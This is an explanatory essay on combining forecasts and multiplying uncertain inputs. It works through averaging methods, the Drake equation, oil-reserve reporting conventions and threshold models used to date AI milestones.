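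| | 25th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 75th percentile (years) | Chance within 5 years | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2.5 | 5 | 9.8 | 50% | 94% |
| Second forecaster | 22.9 | 45 | 88.3 | 1% | 25% |
| Average of probabilities | 4.8 | 15 | 46.5 | 26% | 59% |
| Average of years | 12.7 | 25 | 49.1 | 5% | 47% |

The two averages have the same mean wait, 41 years, and nearly the same 75th percentile. They differ most, proportionally, in the early percentiles. A regulator for whom each year late is three times as bad as each year early should plan for the 25th percentile, which is late 2031 by one method and autumn 2039 by the other.

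Averaging probabilities makes sense if you think one of the forecasters has the right model of the world but can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of arrival within five years is halfway between 50% and 1%. Averaging years makes more sense if both forecasters are estimating the same thing with random errors, so that the truth probably lies between them. People who disagree about AI by decades usually disagree about how it works, such as whether automating AI research would cause a feedback loop. I expect averaging probabilities to work better for their forecasts, because averaging years gives only a 5% chance of arrival within five years, which one of the two forecasters considers 50% likely.

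The difference is even easier to see when two forecasts barely overlap. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the example of two bell curves centred on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities keeps both humps, while averaging the quantiles gives a single hump between them, where neither forecast has much probability.

Averaging years also has the practical drawback that every forecaster needs a date. Two of Samotsvety's eight members gave no 90% date because they put 10% to 20% on AGI never arriving, so the group's average 90% date of 2164 covers only the other six. Counting those two as later than everyone else would make the average infinite and the median 2225. When forecasters are close together and all have dates, the method hardly matters. The average of the group's 50% dates was 2041, and its average probability rose from 31% by 2030 to 63% by 2050, passing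 50% also around 2041.

### The median of the curves

If an odd number of people give forecasts, taking the median removes the need to choose a direction. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when most of them give 2050 a probability of at least 50%. Those same people have a 50% date of 2050 or earlier, so the median 50% date is also 2050 or earlier. The same argument works for any year and any probability, so the vertical median (of probabilities) and the horizontal median (of dates) trace the same curve. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, had already shown it under certain conditions. With an even number of people, the analyst still has to average the middle two answers in one direction or the other, and with only two people this is the same as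 taking the mean.

If a third forecaster with a median of 12 years joins the pair, the median curve is that person's curve, which gives a 74% probability before 2050. If the most sceptical forecaster's median then moved from 45 years to 450, the median curve would not change, but the average probability before 2050 would fall from 64% to 56%, and the average of the three median waits would rise from 21 years to 156.

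The median curve is stable, but it can leave out the disagreement between forecasters. In the example, the middle half of that curve runs from 6 to 24 years away, while averaging the three people's probabilities gives 5 to 36. The 2039 and 2065 quartiles from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel have the same limitation. Each is the median of many people's answers, so the span between them mostly reflects how unsure a typical panellist was.

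A median is also unstable when opinion splits into two camps. If 51 people give a milestone a 5% chance and 49 give it 95%, the median is 5%. If two people switched from 5% to 95%, the median would rise to 95%, while the average would rise by less than two points. Adamczewski found a similar split in the 2023 survey. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

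Adamczewski nevertheless chose the median for a new headline curve, which pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. It reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The pooled 80% date is earlier than both of the dates found by averaging probabilities, which were 2110 for tasks and 2843 for occupations. The switch to the median caused this, because pooling alone would have given a date between the two. A hopeful minority pulls the average up in the early years, and the sceptical minority that flattened the older curves pulls it down later. Using the median removes both effects, so the curve starts lower, ends higher and suggests less uncertainty.

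Adamczewski rates the effect of this choice on the numbers as high, and the confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". The main argument for it was the convenience of getting the same curve in both directions, which seems a weak reason to drop a large minority's view from a headline about expert opinion. The median fairly describes a middle respondent, but the average of probabilities is better for someone who has to act on the whole group's beliefs.

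### Averaging the odds

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n people and convert the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, and it gives more weight to extreme answers than an ordinary average does. Adamczewski compares the pair 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average barely changes when the lower forecast falls tenfold, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to about 1.0%.

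Multiplying forecasters' probabilities is useful if the extreme answers rest on real knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. If one expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw it, the monster is almost certainly under the third. Averaging their probabilities puts only 49.98% on the third bed, while multiplying them puts nearly all the probability there, because each expert's near-zero rules out a bed.

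A very low probability of AGI by 2040 seldom reflects that kind of knowledge. For the two forecasters with medians of 5 and 45 years, the geometric mean of odds gives a 69% probability of AGI before 2050 and a middle half from 8.4 to 26.9 years. The ratio between those quartiles is smaller than in either forecaster's own distribution, even though their medians differ by a factor of nine. Combining forecasts that differ this much should not normally make us more confident than either forecaster was.

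The method fails if anyone answers 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the result 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the result is undefined. In the 2023 survey, at least half of the people asked about the automation of all occupations within ten years answered 0%. The curves fitted to people's answers also come so close to 0% or 100% in most years that a computer can't distinguish them from those values.

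Analysts can cap the extreme answers, but the choice of cap affects the result. Suppose nine people say 50% and one says 0%. If the analyst replaces the zero with 10%, the combined forecast is 45%. With 1% it is 39%, and with 0.1% it is 33%. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average of the survey's probabilities roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with every answer capped at about 10% and 90%. Samotsvety (2022) instead dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest, which is simple and works in a small group as long as no more than one person gives a zero.

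Curve fitting changed Samotsvety's combined 2023 forecast more than the choice of average did. For the probability of AGI arriving by 2100, the group's ordinary average was 81% and its geometric mean of odds was 82%. Atkinson, updating a literature review for Epoch AI, fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers before taking the geometric mean of odds, and got 89%. The extra seven points must come from the fitted curves, which all rise to 100%, even for members who thought AGI might never arrive. Atkinson's combined forecast reached 10% in 2024, earlier than any member's own 10% date.

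### What the tests show

The best-known case for averaging years is a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that the two averages have the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower forecast. They then tested both methods on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

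If several people are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, averaging their probabilities tends to produce a forecast that is too wide, so a narrower one can easily be better. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this about their pooled curves, which they use to describe opinion and do not present as the most accurate forecast. Hora and colleagues found that the median of the curves is better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, in a 2017 study Busetti also favoured averaging quantiles when the individual forecasts had large biases.

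Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite in data from 49 studies of expert judgement. For each study, Cooke tested whether the combined forecast was statistically accurate. Averaging quantiles failed the test at the 5% level in 28 studies, and averaging probabilities with equal weights failed in 2. A perfectly accurate method would fail in two or three of the 49 by chance, so averaging probabilities did about as well as possible. Averaging quantiles gave the most precise forecasts, but they were often overconfident.

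Differences between the forecasters probably explain much of the conflict. Economists who predict next year's inflation work from the same published figures and learn every year how wrong they were. People who forecast advanced AI disagree by decades and have had almost no feedback. The experiments on intervals suggest that their individual ranges may well be too narrow. If so, averaging their years would leave the combined range too narrow, while averaging their probabilities would at least widen it to reflect their disagreement. None of these tests covered dates decades away, so the argument for averaging probabilities of AI milestones depends on AI forecasters resembling the people in the experiments whose ranges were too narrow.

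### Who is in the average

The choice of people can change a combined forecast more than the choice of method. Samotsvety recognised this in 2022 and published separate figures for members who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, before they joined the group. Murphy and colleagues' first wave also over-represented people with ties to effective altruism, who made up about 28% of respondents but 14% of the experts they were trying to represent. Murphy and colleagues gave those respondents less weight, which reduced their share to 12%, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

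Reweighting works only if the sample includes enough people of each kind. The latest 50% date in the summit survey was 2045, so no set of weights could have produced a median later than that.

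## Multiplying uncertain inputs and reporting the result

Forecasters can also build an estimate by multiplying several quantities that they know only roughly. An oil company multiplies the area of a field by its thickness and by the share of the rock that is pore space. Astronomers have estimated the number of civilisations in the galaxy in the same way, and some models of AI progress multiply uncertain inputs to get an arrival date. The quick method is to multiply together the best guesses for each input. The result can be the correct median but several times lower than the mean, and it doesn't show how wide the range is.

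Logarithms turn the problem into addition. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent quantities add. If the inputs have log standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the log standard deviation σ of the product is therefore given by

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ².

A product of independent lognormal inputs is lognormal, because its logarithm is a sum of independent normal variables, which is also normal. With inputs of other shapes, the product still tends towards a lognormal as the number of independent factors grows, but when there are only a few, one very wide or lopsided factor can make the lognormal a poor approximation.

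### Three inputs with a median of 10

For example, three independent lognormal inputs might each have a median of 10 and quartiles of 5 and 20, a factor of 2 either side of the median. Each input then has a log standard deviation of ln 2 / 0.674 = 1.03, and their product has a log standard deviation of √3 × 1.03 = 1.78. The product has a median of 1,000, a 25th percentile of 1,000 × exp(−0.674 × 1.78), or about 300, and a mean of 1,000 × exp(1.78²/2), or about 4,900.

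| | Each input | Product | What you get by multiplying the inputs' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.7 | 102 | 19 |
| 25th percentile | 5 | 301 | 125 |
| Median | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 3,320 | 8,000 |
| 90th percentile | 37 | 9,790 | 52,000 |
| Mean | 17 | 4,880 | 4,880 |

Multiplying the three 25th percentiles gives 125, which is only the 12th percentile of the product. When one input is low, another is often middling or high, so the errors partly cancel. The product's quartiles are a factor of 2^√3 = 3.3 from its median, whereas multiplying the inputs' quartiles gives a factor of 2³ = 8. For three equally uncertain inputs, multiplying the 35th percentiles gives the product's 25th percentile.

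Multiplying the most likely values is worse still. Each of the three inputs has a mode of 3.5, and multiplying these modes gives 42. This is also the mode of the product, but the product is larger than 42 about 96% of the time.

The mean of a product equals the product of the inputs' means whenever the inputs are independent, whatever the shapes of their distributions. The same rule holds for medians if the inputs are lognormal, even when they are correlated, provided that their logarithms jointly follow a normal distribution. It generally fails for the medians of other distributions and for a lognormal's other percentiles, unless the inputs rise and fall in perfect step.

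When a cost is uncertain, the average benefit per unit of cost depends on the average of 1/cost, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average cost. If the cost is distributed like one of the inputs above, its mean is 17, and dividing the benefit by 17 gives an answer that is too low by a factor of 2.9.

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual tool when the inputs have awkwardly shaped distributions. The computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The 1,000th lowest of 10,000 results is then the 10th percentile. Percentiles near the middle stabilise after relatively few draws, but the mean can take many more because a few enormous values affect it so much. With 10,000 draws from the three-input example, the standard error is about 2% for the median and 5% for the mean.

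### When the inputs move together

Correlated inputs add a term for each pair:

σ² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ,

where the second sum runs over the pairs and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of inputs i and j. The table repeats the three-input example with the same correlation for every pair.

| Correlation | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean | Chance of more than 5,000 |
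|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 199 | 428 | 1,000 | 5,020 | 2,210 | 10% |
| 0 | 102 | 301 | 1,000 | 9,790 | 4,880 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 183 | 1,000 | 25,200 | 23,800 | 26% |
| 1 | 19 | 125 | 1,000 | 52,000 | 116,000 | 30% |

The median stays at 1,000 throughout, so anyone who checks only the median won't notice that a correlation is missing. A correlation of 0.5 makes the mean almost five times as large, because high values tend to multiply other high values. At a correlation of 1, multiplying the inputs' percentiles gives the correct percentiles of the product, but a simulation with 10,000 draws can't estimate the mean reliably because the standard error is larger than the mean.

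Forecasters often have reason to expect their inputs to be positively correlated. Someone who is too optimistic about a technology will probably be too optimistic about several of the inputs. Treating the inputs as independent then makes the range for the result too narrow, however carefully the forecaster chose the range for each input.

### The Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. This conflict became known as the Fermi paradox. The usual way to put numbers on it is the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as a product of seven factors:

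N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were certain. (The third author is the Ord of *Broad Timelines*.)

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product of the guesses is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 with intelligent life. If one in a billion were exactly right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when the factors were drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

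The mean is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The median is only about 9, and the product exceeds 100 only about 18% of the time. A random draw can at most double a factor from its best guess of 0.1 to 0.2, but it can also reduce the factor to a tenth or a hundredth of that guess. With nine factors, at least one is likely to be very low. Multiplying the medians doesn't give the median of the product, since each factor's median is 0.1 and their product gives 100 stars rather than 9.

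For the real equation, they first used other people's guesses. Published estimates of N ran from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% were above 100. They took these estimates apart, drew a value for each factor at random from the published ones, and multiplied the draws. Then they repeated the calculation with their own ranges:

| Factor | Meaning | Authors' range |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
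| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets where life starts | See below |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years that a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

All the ranges in the table are log-uniform, so a factor is as likely to fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. For the origin of life, the authors considered how long suitable conditions last, how much suitable material a planet has and how fast the chemistry runs. They judged that the combined uncertainty covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. They therefore gave the rate a lognormal distribution with a median of one origin of life per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The share of planets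 with life is then f_l = 1 − exp(−rate), which can't exceed 1.

| | Published guesses, recombined | Authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that N is below 1 (alone in the galaxy) | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ (alone in the observable universe) | 10% | 38% |

With their own ranges, the mean is more than 80 million times the median. The mean is the product of the seven input means, so it is easy to check by hand. It is so large mainly because of L, which has a median of 1 million years but a mean of about 540 million. Someone told only that the expected number of civilisations is 27 million would be unlikely to guess that the same model gives slightly better than even odds that we are alone in the galaxy.

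The authors then accounted for the failure to detect any aliens. Finding no signals from 1,000 stars raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy only from 52% to 53%, since most civilisations would be too far away to notice. If civilisations tend to spread across the galaxy, the absence of any settlement nearby raises it to 99.6%. These updates mostly affect the estimate for the origin of life. The median of f_l drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median of L falls by about half at most. New evidence about a product usually changes the most uncertain input most. The authors conclude that the lack of detections is only weak evidence that civilisations like ours are short-lived.

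### Objections to the wide range for the origin of life

One critic objected to the structure of the calculation, in which four of the seven factors are fractions. Fractions can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so extra uncertainty about them almost always makes an empty galaxy more likely. The critic pointed out that discovering another possible chemistry for life could widen the range for f_l and so lower its average, even though it adds a way for life to start.

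Readers replied that this asymmetry is the point of the argument. If nobody can rule out that one factor is tiny, an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. Someone would have to show that each factor is above some minimum to bring the paradox back. This seems right as a defence of the main argument, but the critic is also right about new chemistries. A modeller who has evidence for another route to life should raise the centre of the distribution as well as widen it.

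The second objection is that the result depends on the origin-of-life term, and that Sandberg and colleagues had no firm basis for giving it a spread of 50 orders of magnitude. In a rough calculation, the other six factors have a typical product of about 3,000, so N falls below 1 if life starts on fewer than about one habitable planet in 3,000. Their distribution gives that a probability of 47%, which accounts for most of the 52%. Sandberg and colleagues similarly report that setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value still left a 41% chance of N below 1.

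The figure for the observable universe is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the standard deviation were 10 orders of magnitude instead of 50, the 38% would fall to about 10%, and with 5 it would fall below 1%. The critic re-ran the model with a range for f_l based on published estimates and found almost no chance that we are alone in the observable universe, but still about a 50% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With the critic's preferred ranges for all seven factors, including 0.01 to 1 for f_l, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 6%.

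The floor of 0.01 rests partly on a study of how early life appeared on Earth. One reader replied that the study started by treating every probability of life between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That gives only about one chance in a thousand to probabilities below 0.1% before any evidence, so it nearly assumes the conclusion. A log-uniform starting point would have given far more weight to the possibility that life is rare.

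The critic also checked six of the lowest published estimates of f_l and f_i and found that the authors had misreported four. This matters mainly for the 10% in the first column, where the authors' own error range was already 0.2% to 20%. Sandberg has said that removing the very pessimistic estimates doesn't change the overall picture.

The argument against multiplying best guesses still holds. Even with the critic's preferred ranges, the mean of N is about 320 million and the median about 10,000. A 6% chance of an empty galaxy is also far higher than the figure from the toy example's point estimates. The 38% figure is much less well supported, and I would quote it only alongside the assumption about the origin of life.

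### How the oil industry reports a product

Oil companies have multiplied uncertain inputs for decades, and their investors and lenders rely on the results. PetroWiki's *Resources and reserves models* gives a common formula for the barrels of oil in a reservoir:

7,758 × V × NTG × φ × S / B.

V is the volume of rock in acre-feet (area times thickness), NTG is the share of it that is good reservoir rock, φ is the porosity and S is the share of the pore space that holds oil. B corrects for the change in the oil's volume as it rises to the surface. Multiplying the result by the share of the oil that wells can recover gives the recoverable oil.

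The main international rules are in the *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and its partner societies. They call for low, best and high estimates, labelled P90, P50 and P10. The number after the P is the chance that the quantity recovered will equal or exceed the estimate, so P90 is the low figure. Date percentiles instead give the chance of arrival by a given year, so a higher percentile means a later date.

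| Oil industry label | Chance of at least this much | Ordinary percentile | In the three-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P90 (low) | 90% | 10th | 102 |
| P50 (best) | 50% | 50th | 1,000 |
| P10 (high) | 10% | 90th | 9,790 |

The meaning of these labels varies even within the industry. Rose (2013), in *Uncertainties impacting reserves, revenue, and costs*, uses P90 for the large value and says that either convention is acceptable if the user is consistent. A reader who finds "P90" without a definition can tell which convention applies by checking whether it is the smallest or the largest of the three numbers.

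Rose also warns against multiplying percentiles. Three P90 inputs multiply to a P98.7 product, and three P10 inputs to a P1.3. The formula for variances gives these figures if the three inputs are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain. (For two such inputs it gives P96.5, not the P92.7 in Rose's chapter.) AAPG Explorer's *E-v-e-r-y-t-h-i-n-g Has Got to Fit* pairs a P10 volume with a P23 area, which follows from the same arithmetic. A very large oil field would typically have an area, a thickness and a recovery rate that are each moderately high.

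The industry's advice on correlation is less consistent. Rose (1996), in *Making Better Estimates of Prospect Reserves*, calls area, thickness and recovery "nearly always independent". AAPG Explorer says area and thickness often depend on each other, and PetroWiki says many of the natural correlations are positive, which raises the mean and the spread. In water-wet sandstone, for example, more porous rock tends to hold more oil in its pores.

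Rose's rules of thumb may allow for some correlation between inputs. Rose thinks exploration geologists can at best get 80% of their estimates of each input within a factor of 2. For three independent inputs, that means a factor of 3.3 for the volume, but Rose suggests a factor of 5. That would match a correlation of about 0.4, though the 5 might just be a cautious round number. For fields already in development, Rose gives factors of 1.25 for each input and 1.5 for the volume, which is almost exactly what independent inputs would give.

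SPE's rules require evaluators to define and apply the correlations between inputs, but don't specify how large they are. Evaluators must also justify and document the evidence for every input distribution, and should test alternatives. These are good rules for any forecast that multiplies uncertain inputs, because readers can't judge the result without knowing what went into it.

The mean total for several fields is the sum of their means, but the same is not generally true of P90s. If the fields are independent, they are unlikely all to have low outcomes at once, so the true P90 of the total is higher than the sum of the P90s. SPE nevertheless recommends simple addition for reporting above the level of a single project, but warns that the low total may be very conservative and the high total very optimistic.

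A volume range for an undrilled prospect usually assumes that there is oil to find. In PetroWiki's example, a prospect has a 20% chance of success, so the full distribution has an 80% probability of zero volume. The overall median is then zero, and the overall mean is a fifth of the mean given success. The reader needs the chance of success as well as the range, just as a reader given a conditional median date needs the probability that the milestone never happens.

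Some exploration departments check the spread by dividing the high estimate by the low one. GEO ExPro's *Why P10 P90 prospect ratios are meaningless* says that these departments expect a ratio of 40 to 50 for frontier prospects and 5 to 10 near known fields. It objects that the low estimate is often too low because people tie it to the smallest volume they could identify. AAPG Explorer warns instead that low estimates are usually too high. A target ratio is a poor substitute for evidence about the low end, since an analyst can hit it by changing whichever estimate is easier to adjust.

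### What to report

Suppose the three-input example estimates the yearly benefit of a project that is worth doing only if that benefit exceeds 5,000. A short report could read as follows.

The median benefit is 1,000 and the mean is 4,900. There is a 10% chance that the benefit is below 100 and a 10% chance that it is above 9,800. The chance that it exceeds 5,000, the level at which the project pays for itself, is 18%. These figures assume that the three inputs are independent. If their logarithms had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance of exceeding 5,000 would be 26% and the mean would be 24,000. The inputs contribute equally to the spread.

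It is useful to report both the median and the mean because they suit different decisions. A funder who supports hundreds of unrelated projects like this one should care mostly about the mean, since the rare large successes make up for the rest. Someone with a single project will probably get much less than the mean, which is at the 81st percentile here. Readers can also see from the gap between the two numbers that the distribution is lopsided.

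The mean deserves some suspicion when it is far above the median. In the example, 69% of it comes from the top tenth of outcomes, about which the forecaster probably knows least. Only 1.4% of the probability lies above 50,000, but if the benefit could not exceed that limit for some practical reason, the mean would fall by a fifth, to about 3,900, while the median and the 90th percentile would stay the same.

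If a source gives only the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile, a reader can estimate the mean with Swanson's rule, which Rose recommends. The rule adds 30% of the 10th percentile, 40% of the median and 30% of the 90th percentile. It works well for moderate spreads. For the product of three inputs, each with an 80% chance of being within a factor of 2 of its median, the estimate is about 4% too low. In the example here, where the spread is much wider, the rule gives 3,370, which is almost a third too low.

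Readers often most want to know the chance that the result crosses a threshold. Neither average shows how likely the project is to make money, and a reader could easily take the mean of 4,900 to imply nearly even odds. For astronomers asking whether other civilisations exist, the useful threshold is N = 1. SPE's rules also include a threshold, since a company can count any of the oil as "proved" only if the project makes economic sense even in the low case.

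Comparing the squares of the log standard deviations shows which input contributes most to the spread. If one input has quartiles a factor of 10 from its median, and two others have quartiles a factor of 1.5 away, the first accounts for 94% of the variance of the product's logarithm. Removing all doubt about the other two would narrow the product's quartiles only from a factor of 10.7 to a factor of 10, so any further research should go into the first. If the inputs are correlated, these shares no longer add up to the total variance, and it is simpler to fix one input at a time and recalculate the range.

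### When a plain point estimate is enough

This work makes little difference when the input ranges are narrow. If the top of an input's 90% range is twice the bottom, a lognormal's mean is only 2% above its median. For the product of three such independent inputs, the gap is still only about 7%. SPE allows a single value when the low, best and high estimates are not significantly different.

The case for point estimates is stronger when the inputs are crude. A reader can look up a car maker's figure for fuel economy but can't check someone's private 90% range for it. A range made up on the spot also adds the estimator's biases, and a simulation can then turn it into percentiles that look much more precise than the guesses behind them. If only the expected total is needed and the inputs are independent, multiplying their means gives the exact answer for those means, whatever the shapes of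 the distributions.

A point estimate implies a distribution that puts all the probability on a single value, and almost any honest range is better than that. In the Drake equation, using ranges for the inputs changes the conclusion, even though the inputs are very crude. Multiplying best guesses is therefore a poor choice when the inputs are uncertain by large factors and the decision depends on a threshold.

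A reasonable compromise is to give the point estimate with a rough factor of error. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives single figures for the largest risks to humanity over the next century and adds that each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower. If n independent inputs are each uncertain by the same factor k, their product is uncertain by a factor of k^√n at the same level of confidence, which can be calculated without a simulation. For example, four inputs that are each good to within a factor of 3 give a product that is good to within a factor of 9.

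## Turning uncertain inputs into an arrival date

Most models that produce a date estimate how far the technology is from some threshold and divide that distance by how fast it is approaching. Measures of AI progress tend to grow exponentially, so the natural unit of distance is the doubling, and the wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each one takes.

The AI Futures Project used a small model of this kind in August 2026 to date the Automated Coder, the AI that would make a leading company's software engineers dispensable. If AI currently makes programmers u times as fast, and the milestone needs a speed-up of A, then

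wait = d × log₂((A − 1) / (u − 1)),

where d is the doubling time of the excess over 1. (A speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the excess is AI's contribution.) Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is May 2028.

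The evidence for these inputs is thin. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 4 on average. The doubling time comes from comparing that survey with one from seven months earlier, which gave 1.25. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, so it was doubling about every two months. This was lengthened to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, since the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

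| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 4.2 | 21 months |
| Current speed-up of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months |
| Current speed-up of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months |
| Required speed-up of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 months |

The threshold affects the wait less than the doubling time does, because the formula takes the threshold's logarithm. If the required excess were twice as large, the wait would grow by one doubling time, or five months, but if each doubling took twice as long, the wait would grow by 21 months.

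One reader asked why a speed-up of any size would make a company willing to fire its programmers. This is a fair objection to the small model, because an AI that multiplies people's output by 20 may still produce nothing without them. To address it, the group's full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task and calculates the speed-up at that point, which is 32 in the median case. The assumption may well be right, but the speed-up data can't confirm it.

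To get a range, I assume for illustration that the doubling time has quartiles a factor of 1.4 either side of its median and the number of doublings has quartiles a factor of 1.2 either side. These spreads are not Kokotajlo's. By the rule for products of independent lognormal inputs, the quartiles of the wait are a factor of 1.47 either side of its median, at 14 and 31 months, or October 2027 and March 2029. The doubling time accounts for 77% of the variance of the logarithm of the wait, so better evidence on the pace of progress would narrow the forecast much more than a better definition of the threshold.

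### What a small chance of slow progress does

Lognormal inputs rarely produce a speed close to zero. Someone who thinks progress might nearly stop needs a different distribution, which completely changes the late part of the curve.

Let v be the speed in doublings per year and n the number of doublings needed, so the wait is n/v years. The wait exceeds t years when v is less than n/t. If v has a positive probability density h near zero, the probability of this is about h × n/t for large t. The mean wait is the area under the curve of this probability plotted against t. Since the area under 1/t grows without limit, the mean is infinite, even though every possible speed is above zero and the milestone is certain to arrive.

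In the second row of the table, the number of doublings is still 4.2, but every speed between 0 and 4.8 doublings a year is equally likely. The middle speed is 2.4 doublings a year, which is Kokotajlo's five months per doubling.

| Inputs | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 14 months | 21 months | 31 months | 44 months | 6.6 years | 25 months |
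| Any speed from 0 to 4.8 | 14 months | 21 months | 42 months | 8.9 years | 88 years | infinite |

The two forecasts agree up to the median, so a reader who saw only the early percentiles couldn't tell them apart. A simulation wouldn't reveal the infinite mean either, because any finite set of draws has a finite average. With 10,000 draws from the second row, the average would typically be about 10 years, and with a million it would be about 14. If the average keeps rising with more draws, the true mean may not exist.

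A gradual slowdown in progress also lengthens the distribution's late tail. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project how its uncertainty would change over time, it replied in part that it projects computing power and the research workforce will grow more and more slowly. If progress in the lognormal example ran at half speed after the first two years, the median would stay at 21 months, but the 75th percentile would rise from 31 to 38 months and the 90th from 44 to 64.

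Inputs with hard upper and lower limits, by contrast, narrow the range of forecast dates. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa used 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model had 33. He drew them from triangular distributions, which give no probability to anything outside a stated range. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was mid-2032. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. One reader thought the model implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040. Much of that confidence comes from the ranges, since none of them allows for a stall, and a reader who thinks one is possible has to add it to the forecast separately.

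### Biological anchors

The best-known threshold model of AI before these was Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody could measure that, so Cotra based the estimate on the computation needed to train a system comparable to a human brain. The model then projected how soon cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms would make that much computation available. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

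The threshold was uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The effect on the arrival date depends on how fast the computation available to developers grows, adjusted for better algorithms. If it grows tenfold every five years, a thousandfold error in the threshold moves the date by 15 years. Kwa assumed that in early 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold. At that combined rate, the same error moves the date by less than three years.

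Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Later reviews found that this was too slow, and Kwa's figure corresponds to a halving about every five months. Tom Davidson's later model, which has the same kind of threshold, at first gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with updated data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

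Replacing some of the inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' answers lowered the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 47% to about 20%, even though the model's structure stayed the same. In hindsight, the change was probably in the wrong direction. Swapping inputs is still a good test, because it shows how much of a forecast comes from one person's guesses.

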